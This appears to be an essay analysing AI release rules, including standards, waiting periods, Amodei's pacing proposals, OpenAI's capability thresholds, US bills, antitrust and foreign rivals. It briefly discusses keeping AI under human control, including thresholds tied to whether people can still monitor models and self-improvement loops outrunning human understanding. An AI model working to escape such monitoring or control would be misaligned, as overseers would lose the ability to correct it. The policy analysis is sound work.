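The correction also weakens the case for low standards, because they can lead a lab to release earlier than it would with no rule. Qi finds that any standard between 0.32 and 0.93 helps. With the correction, though, both labs would release as soon as they reached a standard of 0.5, because sharing the market then is worth 0.233 to each. The social value would be zero, slightly worse than with no rule. A standard of 0.6 would raise the social value to 0.26.

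### When a fixed delay backfires

Qi finds that a mandatory waiting period makes models worse. Under this rule, a lab announces that its model is ready, stops developing it, and releases it after the waiting period. Qi argues that labs still aim to release at time 0.38, so with a waiting period of 0.19 they announce and stop development at time 0.19, when the model is much worse.

The payoffs don't support this. A lab that announces at time a and releases after a delay Δ earns e^(−r(a+Δ)) × q(a) × its market share. The delay multiplies the payoffs from leading and following by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), which cancels when a lab compares them. The labs would still announce at 0.38 and release the same models later. Social value would rise slightly, from −0.587 to −0.576 by Qi's measure, because the harm would come later.

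The delay does backfire if someone outside the rule sets the deadline. Suppose a foreign rival will release at time 1, and a lab has to release by then to keep its lead. Without a review, the lab can develop its model until time 1 and reach a quality of 0.63. With a frozen review lasting 0.5, it has to stop development at time 0.5 and release a model of quality 0.39.

In both versions, the damage occurs only if development stops during the review. Qi acknowledges that a delay raises quality if labs can keep improving their models. He also points out that when development can suffer setbacks, a review that freezes development removes a lab's option to respond to bad news, while a standard preserves it. A review should therefore let the lab fix the problems testers find, then repeat the affected tests.

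### If better models do more harm

Qi treats quality and safety as one quantity, so the labs in his analysis become safer simply by taking longer. This makes sense for a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, but much less sense for a model that finds software flaws, because a better version also helps attackers more. For example, OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating because of what the model could do well.

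If harm were q² instead of (1 − q)², the rule that was best would become harmful. Two releases at 2.64, Qi's ideal time, would have a social value of −0.61, compared with 0.11 for two releases at 0.38.

Real models have both kinds of risk, so a useful standard has to measure dangerous capability and the strength of safeguards separately, as gates do. Such standards are hard to write. Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly delayed the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Requiring developers to meet a standard that nobody has defined has the same effect as a delay with no fixed end.

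### What the current proposals would delay

By early December 2026, the two leading American labs had each proposed rules for the whole industry, and Congress was considering three major bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none had become law. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

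| Proposal | What has to wait | What anyone could learn meanwhile | Who must comply | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Use of a much stronger model to improve future models | How it behaves under test and in other work | Frontier labs, if Congress passes a law | Records of which model researchers used |
| Anthropic's 14 days | The same use | Early test results | Anthropic, by choice | Reports from staff or assessors inside the lab |
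| Anthropic's training delay | Its next large training run, for at least six weeks | Whether better security and alignment methods work | Anthropic, by choice | Computing records that outsiders can't see |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Progress past each capability level | Whether people can still monitor the models | Labs that agree | Scores on a common test, if an outsider runs it |
| Executive order of June 2026 | New models, during a review of up to 30 days | What government testers find | Federal agencies, and labs where they agree or a statute requires it | An unreviewed release would be public, but internal use would not |
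| FRONTIER Act | Models that the government blocks | Evaluation results | Developers, but with no binding federal safety standards | Gaps between a lab's tests and the government's |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models, until approval | Evaluation results | Developers | An unapproved release would be public |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Blocked models, and possibly growth in capability | What government evaluators see inside labs | Developers | Evaluators could compare reports with daily work |

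In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up with capabilities. On 30 November, he proposed a waiting period before a lab uses a significantly stronger model to improve the next one, a loop that could eventually run without human understanding. The period would not delay the public's access to a model. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

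Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each new model's waiting period, researchers carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use models from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence. Still, both are far below the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might bring.

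A waiting period ends on a set date, whatever the tests find. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. With both rules, developers would have to wait a minimum time, and the government could still stop them from going ahead afterward if the risk was unacceptable. This would be much better than a waiting period alone.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait absurdly short. The waits would add up to 84 days over the six further generations of models he imagines. Lifland gives the experiment more credit, partly because it lets a lab practise the technique.

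The training delay is a larger commercial sacrifice. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. In Lifland's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. That estimate leaves out the value of the better defences the delay is meant to produce.

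Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but a published schedule, fixed before the delay and checked by an outsider, would be much better evidence.

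On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and labs would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

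OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to saturate. But reinforcement learning and new tools can make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models gained dangerous capabilities. OpenAI sensibly wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which is more closely related to the danger.

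The larger problem is that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal amounts to "there are no limits". That is fair today, although a common measure would be a necessary first step towards a real limit.

The executive order offers a short review that could start sooner than one created by a new statute. Its time limit protects labs from open-ended delay, but it also rewards a lab for answering testers slowly, unless the limit excludes the time testers spend waiting for answers. An executive order is easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

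Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act most resembles drug approval, because a developer would need permission before it released an advanced model. But it would not cover dangers that could arise earlier, during training or internal use. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of these earlier stages by placing government evaluators inside companies. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and OpenAI released at least nine models in under three months this autumn.

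Any of these rules will work only if developers lose more by lying than by waiting. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed banning false statements about safety tests, with penalties that rise with global revenue, protection for whistleblowers and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability for careless developers, even those that comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own, which is right for disasters that would cause more damage than a lab could pay for.

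### When labs would keep to a common pace

A rule is easier to enforce if each lab wants to follow it when it expects its rivals to do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe how two firms might show this kind of restraint. When the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause until the research catches up, then advance at its pace. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up. The leader moves to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then stops until its rival or the research reaches it.

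The threat of a renewed race helps sustain cooperation, because if one firm stops holding back, its rival will too. Cooperation is more likely when firms are more patient, safety research is faster, and the danger is greater.

The speed of safety research is the easiest of these for a government to influence. In the earlier example with α = 2 and β = 1, and with a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms race if safety research advances half as fast as they can develop their models. If it advances three-quarters as fast, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, so the firms still need a reason to expect restraint from each other. A public commitment or a law could provide one.

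Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, so the model supports rules that reveal what labs have in training, such as reports to a regulator or assessors inside the company, over rules that cover only public releases. It also supports Amodei's limit on internal research use, provided someone can check that labs comply.

In this model, if countries agree to pause when capabilities are already ahead of safety research, the danger continues until the research catches up, which could take months. If a disaster would hurt only people outside the firms, a government would have to make the firms bear more of the harm or enforce the pace directly.

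### Incumbents and antitrust law

Rules can protect the leading companies. A gate that costs every developer 5 takes 5% of the value of a release worth 100, but half the value of one worth 10. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's September plan would require practices Anthropic already follows. He also warns that evaluators who depend on the industry for money or future jobs will be lenient, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was with Enron.

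These are strong objections to letting labs design and police their own rules, but they support public enforcement rather than no rules. Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small developers by covering only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It also suggests pooled funding for evaluators and assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would answer much of Karpf's complaint about capture. The size limits would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, but publicly funded tests would let a regulator cover such companies without driving them out of the market.

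Antitrust law is another obstacle, because American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise among labs to delay their products might count as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. Agreements to delay also invite suspicion because labs that chose their own pace could use safety as an excuse to put off costly improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case.

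A wait that Congress imposes largely avoids the problem, because each lab obeys the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. If labs need to coordinate, Congress could allow them to share safety results and agree on tests, but not on prices or customers.

Qi argues that more competitors lead to earlier releases, so antitrust policy could make AI less safe. In his example, adding a third lab brings the first release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17. But this assumes that the leader still gets 70% of the market with three labs. If its share fell to 50% and the others got 25% each, the first release would be delayed to about 0.47. Antitrust policy does conflict with safety where the first lab to release takes most of the market however many competitors it has, but this is a weak argument for protecting monopolies in general.

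### Foreign and open-weight rivals

A national rule can't bind a lab abroad, and nobody can recall published weights. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-month delay would fit within a lead of that size but use up a third to two-thirds of it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that America can slow China in other ways, such as export controls on chips.

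That is a good reply to the claim that any delay loses the race, but it can't justify a delay of many years, which Lifland thinks is needed to make the risk very small. He therefore wants a pause in AI research and an agreement with China, while Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Their disagreement depends mainly on how long safety research will take, which nobody can yet estimate well.

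Once an equivalent open-weight model is public, waiting no longer gives defenders a head start. Qi shows that a slower developer may publish its weights to weaken the leader's hold on the market, and that the leader would then hurry to release first. A rule should therefore apply to published weights at the same danger level as hosted models, and let a regulator shorten a wait when an equivalent model is already public. It should not allow this when the wait is meant for testing how the model itself behaves, because a rival's model provides no evidence about that.

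### Benefits lost to delay

Waiting also keeps useful models from people who need them. In the running illustration, a model that has passed both gates has an expected harm of 3.9. If waiting another month means losing benefits of 5, the wait isn't worthwhile even if it would remove all the remaining harm. A model that has passed only gate one has an expected harm of 18.3, so waiting a month is worthwhile if it removes more than about 27% of that harm.

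A fixed wait for every model would waste time on the safest ones. A better rule would impose a wait only on models above a certain capability level, end it early if the model meets the pass mark, and require the regulator to name the missing evidence before extending it. Vetted defenders and medical researchers could have access during the wait, as long as this limited release would not do more harm than good.
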